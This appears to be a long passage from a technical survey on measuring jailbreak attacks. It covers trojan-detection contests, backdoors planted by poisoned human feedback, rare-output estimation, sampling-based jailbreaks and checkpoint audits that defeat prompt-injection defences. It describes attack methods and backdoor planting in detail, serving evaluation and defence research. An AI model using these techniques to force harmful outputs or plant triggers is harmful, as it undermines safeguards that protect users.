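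Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define the two measures that decided the ranking. Recall measures how closely the submitted inputs match the planted triggers. For one target string,

Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y ∈ Y} max_{x ∈ X} BLEU(x, y)

where Y is the set of planted triggers and X is the set of submitted inputs. BLEU is a score from machine translation that compares two texts by the short runs of words they share, and it goes from 0 for no match to 1 for identical texts. Each planted trigger counts with its best match, and the organisers averaged the result over the target strings.

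The other measure is the reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR. The organisers gave each submitted input to the model and let it generate as many characters as the target string has. REASR is the average BLEU score between this output and the target. It depends only on what the model outputs, so an input that looks nothing like a planted trigger can still get the maximum score.

REASR is almost the same as the pass rate used for other known-solvable targets, except that an output with a few of the right words earns partial credit. The final ranking used the average of recall and REASR.

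| Attack on the smaller model | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT (an older gradient attack) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

### Weak and strong searches for the same strings

Every string in the challenge had ten planted triggers, so the low REASR values in the first four rows mean the attacks missed solutions. The organisers had trained the models to resist attacks such as PEZ and GCG. An evaluator who didn't know about the triggers and had only these four attacks might have concluded that the training had worked and that the strings were nearly unreachable.

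The last row rules this out. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe winning the contest for the smaller model with a modified GCG. They changed its loss to concentrate on the target tokens the model was least likely to produce, and tuned its settings. The attack forced every target string on their own computers, but the official scores were 97% and 98% for the two models because the numerical rounding was slightly different.

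Speed may explain part of the contrast between the two versions of GCG. Tuning cut the average time to force a string from 120 to 17 seconds. The winning team submitted 1,600 inputs, 20 for each of the 80 strings. At 120 seconds each, these would have taken about 53 hours, more than the two days allowed, compared with under eight hours at 17 seconds each. A low success rate can therefore reflect the time budget as much as the method, and the table doesn't specify how long the public version ran.

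ARCA's REASR was also five times that of the public GCG code. This is another sign that GCG would not necessarily beat ARCA on the rare-token test, but the comparison is uncertain because the running times are unknown.

The winning team could start from known triggers, which a jailbreak attacker wouldn't have. Straznickas and colleagues found that the search went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated string. Sometimes one to three steps were enough to turn that trigger into one for the new string. They suspected that fine-tuning had connected the triggers inside the model. The near-perfect REASR therefore shows how well their attack works on models with 1,000 planted triggers, 200 of which they knew. It may be much lower on an ordinary model.

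### Why recall stayed at the random baseline

Nobody found the planted triggers. The highest recall was about 0.17. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because such sentences share some words with the planted triggers by chance. Straznickas and colleagues give a range of 0.14 to 0.16 for random inputs. Most of the attacks in the table scored lower, probably because their strings looked less like English sentences.

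Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports the same contrast for the smaller model, with a REASR of about 0.99 and a recall of about 0.17 against a baseline of 0.14. The data come from the same challenge, so this isn't independent confirmation. Maloyan attributes the gap to the enormous number of possible triggers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the winning attack searched the same space and found working inputs for every string.

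A better explanation is that many other inputs also worked, and the loss did not steer the search towards the planted ones. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at the planted triggers. If a planted trigger were the best input in its neighbourhood, the attack would stay there. It stayed at about 33% of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and at only 5.5% in an earlier version that the organisers had released for practice.

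GCG moved from the other triggers to nearby inputs that forced the target string more strongly. Fifty steps reduced the loss by about 30% in the final version and 70% in the practice version. An attack that minimises this loss will therefore tend to move away from a planted trigger, even if it starts on one. The team tried several other losses to favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

Some of the unplanned triggers may have existed before the fine-tuning, but Straznickas and colleagues think that many were a side effect of it. Training a model to produce a string after ten particular sentences can also make the string more likely after many other inputs. An evaluator who plants one solution may therefore unknowingly create thousands and make the target far easier than intended.

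Measuring an attack's power requires scoring the effects of the inputs it finds. If the challenge had counted only exact matches with the planted triggers, the winning attack would have looked useless, even though it made the model produce nearly every target string. Recall measures how well an attack uncovers what someone did to the model, which matters to an investigator who suspects sabotage, but it doesn't measure whether the attack can find a jailbreak.

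### Universal jailbreak triggers

The targets in the 2023 challenge were fixed strings. Rando and Tramèr (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a trigger closer to a jailbreak. They assumed that one of the people rating a model's answers during safety training is a saboteur, who adds a secret word to harmful requests and rates the harmful answers as better. The trained model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with almost any that contains the word.

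*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find such triggers. The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to be harmless and planted a different trigger in each, poisoning 25% of the training data to make the effect strong. Teams had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers appended it to 2,300 questions that the teams hadn't seen and scored the answers with a separate reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful text. Matching the planted trigger earned no extra points.

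The table gives the average score of the answers for each model, with the totals in the last column. Twelve teams took part, and the bottom three rows show the prize winners.

| Appended string | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| Team TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
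| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Team Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The planted triggers lowered the total by 49.8 points. TML's strings produced 91% of this drop, Mitka's 84% and Cod's 65%. Random strings also lowered the total, from 12.6 to 4.2 on a smaller set of questions. Four of the twelve teams ended at 4.0 or higher, so their searches did little or no better than random strings.

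The results for model 4 show why the organisers were right to score submissions by their effect. Mitka recovered the planted trigger exactly. TML's string shared no tokens with that trigger but produced more harmful answers, scoring −7.1 against Mitka's −5.2. A test based on matching the planted trigger would have given Mitka full marks and TML none. For model 5, Mitka found the planted phrase without its final exclamation mark, and this version was almost as effective as the original.

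On model 1, by contrast, all twelve teams fell well short of the planted trigger, which scored −12.0. The best string any team found scored −7.0. Without the planted trigger, the organisers could not have known that behaviour this harmful was reachable. A planted solution can therefore show how far an attack underestimates the worst case, even when the attack partly succeeds.

Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper bound on how badly a model can behave, because the teams hardly ever beat them. They count one string that did, but their leaderboard shows two for model 4, one from TML and one from a lower-placed team that scored −6.0. The conclusion also relies on the teams' failure to find stronger strings, but they missed the planted trigger on several models, so they could have missed stronger strings that nobody planted.

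The two leading teams also relied on information that a jailbreak attacker wouldn't have. All five models came from the same original model, and a planted trigger appeared so often in the training data that the model's representation of the trigger's tokens changed much more than usual. TML compared the five models to narrow the 32,001 tokens in the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and to 480 for model 1. Mitka used a similar comparison, then guessed missing pieces of an English phrase after the organisers hinted that some triggers were readable.

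These results show that the teams could detect traces of the planting, but they give little evidence of how well the teams' searches would work without such traces. TML's string for model 4 is more informative, because the team found it by using gradients to make refusals less likely, without comparing models. Cod's total of −20.4 is also a better guide to what an attack can do on its own, though Cod too had help from an earlier poisoned model, which supplied the harmful answers that the team's search aimed for.

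### Triggers that nobody planted

The largest study of planted triggers was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2019 to detect sabotaged models and later added methods for repairing them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of finding a trojan in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, much as an attack searches for a jailbreak.

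Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew larger. Weight analysis was faster but worked best on small models. A method that worked for images often failed for text.

The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, which are false shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit them just like planted triggers, so an inspector who finds a working trigger can't be sure that anyone put it there. Teams in the 2023 challenge had the same difficulty. They found many triggers that worked but couldn't tell which ones had been planted.

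According to Reese and colleagues, removing a trojan without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. Known repairs reduce the threat, but some of the hidden behaviour may survive. After a repair, the evaluator no longer knows that the planted trigger works, so a solution is no longer guaranteed and a search that finds no trigger is ambiguous.

According to the final report, traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The teams in the 2023 challenge, where REASR was near-perfect, had an easier problem because they knew exactly which strings to force. An inspector usually doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is, and cryptographic methods might even hide a trigger from every efficient search. A jailbreak evaluator chooses the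 target behaviour in advance, so the evaluator's problem is closer to that of the 2023 teams.

Anyone testing a jailbreak attack on a model with planted triggers should also run it on a copy without them. If the attack reaches the target equally often on both copies, the planting hasn't made the task easier. If it succeeds only on the altered copy, it may be finding the planted triggers or exploiting side effects of the training, and we still don't know how well it works on the original model. The teams in the 2023 challenge had the original Pythia models, but neither Maloyan and colleagues nor Straznickas and colleagues report how often their attacks could make those models produce the same strings.

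## Measuring how common solutions are

The difficulty of a known-solvable target depends heavily on how common its solutions are, so an evaluator needs a rough estimate of their frequency to interpret a pass rate. Random sampling can provide this estimate. It can also put an upper limit on how common solutions could be for a model that nobody has broken.

### The solution rate

The solution rate p is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution D is a solution:

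p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

Here M(x) is the model's output for the input x, and C equals 1 if that output shows the target behaviour and 0 otherwise. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses this definition for any yes-or-no property of an output.

A solution rate is only meaningful alongside the input distribution it was measured on, because the same model can have very different rates for the same target under different distributions. In the GPT-2 test, the inputs were random token sequences followed by a fixed piece of text. Wu and Hilton used eight other distributions, including random English words, Spanish tokens and hexadecimal characters.

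Sampling token sequences at random also produces some that no user could type, because a chat application converts typed text into tokens by its own rules. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak research, checked 750,000 candidate prompts from GCG runs and found that, in some cases, up to 15% of those that had passed the usual filters could not be produced by typing text. An evaluator studying attacks through a chat window should exclude these sequences from the distribution.

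The model's output can also be random, because chat software usually samples each token according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one. At higher temperatures, an input x has some probability a(x) of producing the target behaviour on any one try, and the chance that a random input succeeds with a single reply is the average of a(x) over D.

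This average doesn't distinguish a few inputs that always work from many that rarely work. Suppose that on model A, one input in a million always works and the rest never do, while on model B, every input has a one-in-a-million chance of working on each reply. Both averages are 10⁻⁶, but someone who picks one input at random and requests a million replies will almost certainly fail on model A and has a 63% chance of at least one success on model B.

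Carlini and colleagues avoided the issue by setting the temperature to zero. They suggest that when outputs are random, an input might count as harmful only if a(x) exceeds some threshold ε. If ε is above one in a million, model B has no solutions, although a user who keeps trying can still get the target behaviour out of it.

### How often blind search succeeds

A random input misses with probability 1 − p. If m independent tries all have to miss, the probability is (1 − p)^m, so random search succeeds with probability

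1 − (1 − p)^m ≈ 1 − e^(−pm)

At p = 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% after a thousand tries, 9.5% after 100,000 and 63% after a million. Reaching 95% takes about three million tries.

With these figures, we can compare the pass rates on the GPT-2 test with random search. If every target had a solution rate of exactly 10⁻⁶, random search would match ARCA's 11.1% with about 118,000 tries per target and GBDA's 3.1% with about 31,500. Under that assumption, each attack did better than random search only if it used fewer queries.

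Carlini and colleagues don't report how many queries either attack used, so readers can't tell whether the gradients helped. With GCG's usual budget of 256,000 queries, random search would have a pass rate of 22.6%. If GCG had a pass rate of 25% on the same test, it would look twice as good as ARCA but be barely better than random search.

### No hits in n samples

When a random sample contains no solution, the same formula gives an upper limit on the solution rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of n misses in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

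p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of n inputs contains no solutions, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a million inputs, the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁶.

This limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is weak. There are about 10^94 sequences of 20 GPT-2 tokens, so it still allows about 3 × 10^88 solutions. To lower the limit below one solution, the evaluator would need about 3 × 10^94 samples, three times the number of sequences.

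The limit applies to anyone who draws inputs from the same distribution. In a thousand tries, such a person has at most about a 0.3% chance of finding a solution. The limit therefore helps in judging how often ordinary users will trigger failures by accident, provided the sample resembles what they type. Even then, a service that handles a billion such inputs could see up to 3,000 failures without exceeding the limit. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who follows gradients, because that attacker draws from a different distribution.

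Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, apply the rule to whole searches instead of single inputs. Each search looks for a paraphrase that makes a classifier misjudge the sentiment of financial news. If a search fails on all of n randomly chosen texts, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on at most about 3/n of similar texts. They stress that this limit applies only to the search procedure tested, because an adversary could use a better one. For a jailbreak attack that fails on all 50 requests tested, the exact limit is 5.8%, and it applies only to that attack with those settings.

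### One hit in a million

The targets in the GPT-2 test had an intended solution rate of 10⁻⁶. With a million samples per text, this corresponds to a token that appeared exactly once. A single hit is very little data. The usual exact method for a 95% interval looks for the lowest rate that gives at least one hit 2.5% of the time, and the highest rate that gives at most one hit 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−np) = 0.025,  so np ≈ 0.025
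e^(−np)(1 + np) = 0.025,  so np ≈ 5.57

With n = 1,000,000, the interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, so its upper end is about 220 times its lower end. The table shows how this range affects the random-search baseline.

| Tries | Rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43% |
| 256,000 | 0.6% | 23% | 76% |
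| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 63% | 99.6% |

Averaging over many targets probably wouldn't resolve this uncertainty, because Carlini and colleagues chose the rarest token they had observed, which makes overestimates more likely than underestimates. For example, if GPT-2 can produce a thousand unusual tokens after some text, each with a true rate of 10⁻⁸, a million samples will contain about ten of them, once each. Whichever one becomes the target will have an estimated rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too high. The estimate can't be lower, because a token must appear at least once to be observed.

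Choosing the rarest token can also have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. A token with a true rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ may appear only once by chance, which makes it more likely to be chosen. Which effect is larger depends on how many tokens there are at each rate. GPT-2 has more than 50,000 tokens, and most hardly ever fit a given context, so very rare candidates probably outnumber the others and the estimates are probably too high on average.

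If so, the targets were harder than intended, random search would do worse than the formula predicts, and ARCA's 11.1% would be more respectable. An evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the target from one sample and estimating its rate from a second. At a true rate of 10⁻⁶, a second sample of 100 million would contain about 100 hits, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. It would take less compute to skip the estimate and run random search on the finished test cases with the same number of queries as the attack, as Zimmermann and colleagues recommend for image classifiers.

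### Estimating rates too low to sample

For some targets, even a hundred million samples would be too few. Wu and Hilton looked for methods that can estimate rates this low from a small number of model calls, and checked them against brute force on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. For each model and input distribution, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and recorded how often each token was the most probable next one. They picked 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method only 2^16 (65,536) calls to estimate them.

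With that budget, plain sampling has a 6% chance of finding a token with a rate of 10⁻⁶ and a 0.007% chance at 10⁻⁹. Even the brute-force rates are imprecise at the lower end, because they rest on few occurrences. A token with a measured rate just above 10⁻⁹ appeared about five times in 4.3 billion inputs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution r in which solutions are more common, then corrects for having done so:

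p = average over x drawn from r of [D(x)/r(x)] × C(M(x))

D(x) and r(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the two distributions. If r makes a solution a thousand times more likely than D does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a hit. Wu and Hilton built r in two ways. The simpler method uses gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, with steps adapted from GCG, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together.

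The second family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a solution. Its main method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on random inputs and stores each input's activation, the list of numbers from which the model computes its final scores. It splits every activation into two parts and combines each first part with each second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many would produce the target token. The estimate is sound if the two parts are statistically independent, but QLD only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker property.

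Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But if importance sampling never finds a solution, it returns an estimate of zero, which is as ambiguous as a failed attack. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the method is likely to fail when solutions are hard to find. QLD can return a positive estimate in such cases, but some of its artificial activations may correspond to no possible input, so a positive estimate doesn't prove that a solution exists.

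The zeros also complicated the scoring. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true rate p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. To get finite scores, they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true rates in practice, since the method is meant to estimate them. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

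They also propose a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then copies the survivors, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the current cutoff, and repeats with a higher cutoff. If a tenth of the population survives each of six rounds, the estimate is 0.1^6, or 10⁻⁶. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so any error in that fit carries over to the estimate.

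When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, this method did better than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily. An evaluator worried about catastrophic failures might prefer QLD for this reason, even though its estimates are less accurate.

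In 2025, Erik Jones, who had led the work on ARCA, and colleagues proposed another method, suited to models with random outputs. It measures a(x), the probability that prompt x produces the target behaviour, for a modest number of prompts. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the highest a(x) among far more prompts. The forecast assumes that the larger set continues the pattern of the smaller one, so it would miss a secret trigger that resembles none of the sampled prompts.

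The estimators tested by Wu and Hilton are unlikely to work unchanged on jailbreaks. Their targets were single tokens and their inputs were made of independently drawn tokens, whereas a harmful reply runs to many tokens and can take many forms. Their data would still make good test cases for attacks, because all 256 tokens are reachable and most of their solution rates were measured far better than those of the targets in the GPT-2 test. An evaluator could run GCG on these tokens and see how its pass rate falls as solutions become rarer.

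### Repeated sampling as an attack

On real chat models, the solution rate for some simple distributions of prompts is so high that random sampling is a practical jailbreak. Two attacks do this without using gradients. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) makes random changes to a request, such as altering capital letters and swapping characters, until a version works. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes LIAR, which leaves the request unchanged and adds up to 30 tokens of ordinary text written by GPT-2 after it.

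Beetham and colleagues tested LIAR on 104 harmful requests and six target models. On average, it succeeded for 33% of requests with one sample, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. GCG succeeded for 86% with one optimized suffix, which took about 15 minutes to find, whereas LIAR can generate a hundred suffixes in under 15 seconds. GCG's optimization appears to add 54 percentage points over one random LIAR suffix and seven over a hundred.

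The way the success rate grows with the number of samples also shows that solution rates vary between requests. If every request had the same solution rate, the success rate with one sample would determine the success rate for any number of samples through the random-search formula. The table compares this prediction with the measured results for different small models that write the suffixes.

| Target and suffix writer | 1 sample | 10 samples, predicted | 10 samples, measured | 100 samples, predicted | 100 samples, measured |
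|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six targets, GPT-2 | 33% | 98% | 60% | over 99.9% | 79% |
| Vicuna-7B, GPT-2 | 13% | 74% | 53% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| Vicuna-7B, GPT-2 trained on medical papers | 20% | 89% | 76% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B, TinyLlama | 7% | 51% | 37% | 99.9% | 89% |

The measured rates are lower because some requests succeed almost every time while others rarely do, and additional samples are wasted on the first kind. In the top row, differences between the six target models also lower the rates. An evaluator who used the simple formula to extrapolate from one sample to a hundred would be far too confident that the remaining requests have no solution. The solution rate also depends heavily on the distribution. In the lower three rows, Vicuna's average rate nearly triples when the writer changes from TinyLlama to the medical GPT-2.

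Some of these successes may not be real jailbreaks, because the experiments only checked the opening of each reply for refusal phrases.

Beetham and colleagues also prove a bound on how far LIAR falls short of the best possible writer of suffixes:

gap ≤ KL(ρ\*, ρ₀) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of samples, ρ₀ is the distribution from which LIAR draws its suffixes, ρ\* is the best possible distribution, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The bound shrinks to zero as N grows, so the paper concludes that LIAR provably approaches an optimal jailbreak.

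The proof measures the gap by rank rather than as a difference in success rates. Each suffix's score is the logarithm of the fraction of suffixes ρ₀ might produce that it beats. A suffix better than 99% of the others scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01, and the best possible score is 0. If there are no ties, the best of N samples scores −1/N on average, so the best of 100 is already within 0.01 of the optimum. The theorem therefore guarantees a high rank, but it doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. If one suffix in a million is a solution, a hundred samples will contain no solution 99.99% of the time, even though the best of them ranks very near the top.

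The bound also depends on which suffixes ρ₀ can produce. LIAR samples each token from GPT-2's 50 most likely tokens, which leaves at most 50^30, or about 10^51, of the 10^141 possible 30-token suffixes. If every solution lies outside this set, KL is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee, and no number of samples will find a solution.

Results on stronger models show directly that LIAR misses solutions. With a hundred attempts each on GPT-4.1, LIAR succeeded for 37% of requests and AdvPrompter, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, succeeded for 62%. If the judge's verdicts are correct, at least 62% of the requests were solvable, so LIAR's power was at most about 59%.

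### Asking again without an attack

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) removes all randomness from the input. The researchers sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times with identical wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

With one reply per request, none of the three evaluation methods found any successes. With a hundred replies per request, at least one reply succeeded for 100% of requests according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing the replies were. One researcher who read the replies informally estimated the figure at about 42%.

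The two results are consistent. If every request had the same success rate per reply, a 50% chance of at least one success in a hundred replies would imply a rate of about 0.7%. Sampling one reply to each of 50 requests would then produce no successes about 71% of the time. A refusal on the first try is therefore weak evidence that all hundred replies would be refusals.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly approves one in 200 harmless replies, it will approve at least one in a set of 100 harmless replies 39% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found that some replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent, which helps explain the implausible 100%. They call for validating judges on the whole procedure, including picking the best of many replies.

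Under the strictest of the three evaluation methods, the best of eight jailbreak attacks on Llama 2 succeeded for 30% of the same requests, and GCG for 18%. Sending the unmodified request a hundred times succeeded for 50%. The comparison is unfair to the attacks, because most of them were evaluated on only one to five replies. But it shows why Nguyen and colleagues want every attack compared with the unmodified request, using the same settings and number of replies. Without this baseline, an evaluator may credit an attack with successes that came from sending more requests.

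Settings can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that embeds the request in a science-fiction story first succeeded for 32% of requests, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded for 64%. When the researchers allowed the story attack five replies instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. Because they changed both the number of replies and the number of searches for the rewriting attack, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. They also didn't repeat the full runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

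Maple and colleagues argued in 2026 that evaluators should report how success is distributed across configurations, not just the success rate from one. A curve of success against the number of tries would be more informative than a single percentage, because it distinguishes a low risk per try from real resistance. *AdversariaLLM* records the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample replies to it. GCG uses nearly all its compute on finding the prompt and Best-of-N uses nearly all of its compute on sampling, so a single total would not show which attack is less demanding for a particular attacker.

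### When sampling can replace a full search

Random sampling can replace a full search if the evaluator knows that solutions, if any exist, occur at or above some minimum rate. Taking three divided by that rate as the number of samples then gives at least a 95% chance of finding a solution if any exist. A useful minimum is hard to justify. Every finite search space has one, since a single solution among S inputs gives a rate of 1/S, but that rate requires 3S random samples, three times as many trials as testing every input once.

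Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a better justification for cases where nearby inputs have similar effects. They describe the paraphrases of a text by q continuous coordinates and use a second language model to measure each paraphrase's distance from the original meaning. The attacker may move up to a distance η. Suppose every point in a slightly smaller region lies within δ of a candidate. If no candidate changes the classification, then no paraphrase within η − 2δ of the original does either. If δ is a tenth of η, a failed search certifies robustness up to 80% of η.

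The guarantee holds only close to the original text, where the models' responses are approximately linear. The number of random samples needed for such a cover grows exponentially with q. In their experiments with continuous coordinates, q was at least 32, so a spacing of a tenth would take more than 10^30 samples.

An attacker who knows which direction changes the classifier's score fastest needs far fewer points, about ten for the same spacing, because they only have to cover a line. But this shortcut relies on the same linear approximation as a gradient attack, so it can't be an independent check on one.

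Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the result about random samples doesn't cover text generators that choose among discrete paraphrases. Jailbreak prompts are discrete too, so a failed prompt is little evidence about similar prompts. The measured rates don't suggest a natural minimum either. Wu and Hilton's targets stop at 10⁻⁹ only because 4.3 billion samples can't measure anything much rarer.

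## Finding solutions on a model that an attack failed to break

Random sampling rarely finds a solution on a well-defended model, and the evaluator's main attack may fail too. The evaluator can still show that a solution exists by finding one another way. Researchers have done this by searching with information an outsider wouldn't have, allowing other kinds of input, and adapting the attack to the defence.

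If the original attack could have tried the newly found solution, it failed because its search missed that solution. A solution outside the original search space still shows that the model is vulnerable, but the original search space may have contained no solutions.

### Starting from training checkpoints

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers can save intermediate copies, called checkpoints. A defended model's early checkpoints are usually still easy to attack. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) used checkpoints to audit StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it processes. In the main test, a harmless injected instruction told the model to print a fixed word, and the attack could change a suffix placed after that instruction. An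 attack succeeded if the reply began with the word, so the evaluation didn't need a judge.

Standard GCG attacks only the finished model and starts from a row of exclamation marks. The audit first runs GCG on an early checkpoint, then starts from the resulting suffix on a later checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so the researchers expected a suffix that works on one to be close to a suffix that works on the next.

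On Llama-3-8B defended with SecAlign, standard GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 prompts after 500 steps. Running it for as many steps as the audit had used helped little. With checkpoints, GCG reached success rates of up to 96% against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ on the three models tested. Two further tests on the same SecAlign-defended Llama model compare the searches at an equal number of steps.

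| Test | Standard GCG | GCG with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suffix for each of 20 prompts, all with different injected instructions | 15% | 80% |
| One suffix for 198 prompts that the search had not used | 0% | 75% |

At least 80% of the 20 prompts in the test had a solution, so standard GCG's power was at most 15/80, or about 19%. When an attack with that power fails, the odds of robustness rise by a factor of only about 1.2.

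These results prove that solutions exist because every suffix counted as a success works on the finished model. Anyone can confirm this without a checkpoint by attaching the suffix to the prompt and reading the reply. The checkpoints only changed where each search started, so standard GCG had missed suffixes that it could have tried.

The results don't prove that an outsider could find those suffixes. An attacker who has only the finished model can't follow the same route from checkpoint to checkpoint, so a working suffix may exist but not be practical to find.

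Yang and colleagues therefore tested separately what an outsider could do. In one experiment, they created 51 substitute checkpoints by blending only the weights of the original Llama-3-8B and its defended version in different proportions. The search succeeded for 18 of 20 prompts (90%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 97%). Anyone can repeat this if both sets of weights are public.

Yang and colleagues also took the single suffix they had found on the SecAlign-defended Llama model and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defence. It worked for 64% of prompts without access to that model's weights, whereas a suffix from standard GCG worked for none. Suffixes found on defended Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer to it at all. An outsider attacking a closed model this way would need a closely related model on which to find the suffix.

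The audit of individual prompts also assumes that the attacker knows the whole prompt. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so the single suffix's 75% success rate is a better guide to how well a real prompt injection would work.

### Attacking through images

In 2023, when text attacks had rarely made Vicuna produce toxic output, Carlini and colleagues also attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, which all accept images. In Mini GPT-4, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and another component converts these into the format that the language model uses for tokens. The language model is Vicuna, and the developers left its weights unchanged.

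The attack started from an image of random noise and used PGD to adjust the pixels until the reply began with a chosen toxic phrase. The researchers allowed at most 500 steps and set no practical limit on how far the image could change. The attack succeeded in every case on all four models.

The text attacks had the same goal, but the image attack's search was easier because pixels, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. Its success also shows that alignment training had not removed the models' ability to produce toxic text. For a product that accepts pictures, these images are themselves jailbreaks.

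Image jailbreaks don't prove that a text jailbreak exists, because text can give the language model far fewer distinct inputs than images can. The model converts each text token to a fixed vector from a table. Llama 2's table has about 32,000 vectors, each a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. Text can therefore supply only one of those 32,000 vectors at each position, whereas an image can also produce vectors that lie between them.

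As a one-dimensional example, suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input is between 0.42 and 0.47, but tokens can supply only multiples of 0.1. An attack that can use any number will soon find 0.45, but no token works. Rounding 0.45 gives 0.4 or 0.5, which are both harmless. With real models, an attacker would have to round many vectors at once, and the errors could combine to destroy the effect.

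A model receives every text as a sequence of vectors, so if no sequence of vectors could make it produce some output, no text could either. Failing to find an image that causes the output wouldn't show that no such sequence exists, because images can produce only some of the possible vectors and the search might miss an image that works.

### Changing the prompt as well as the search

R2D2 is a language model trained to resist GCG. In earlier tests, GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests. The best earlier attack, which uses another language model to propose and refine prompts, succeeded on 61%.

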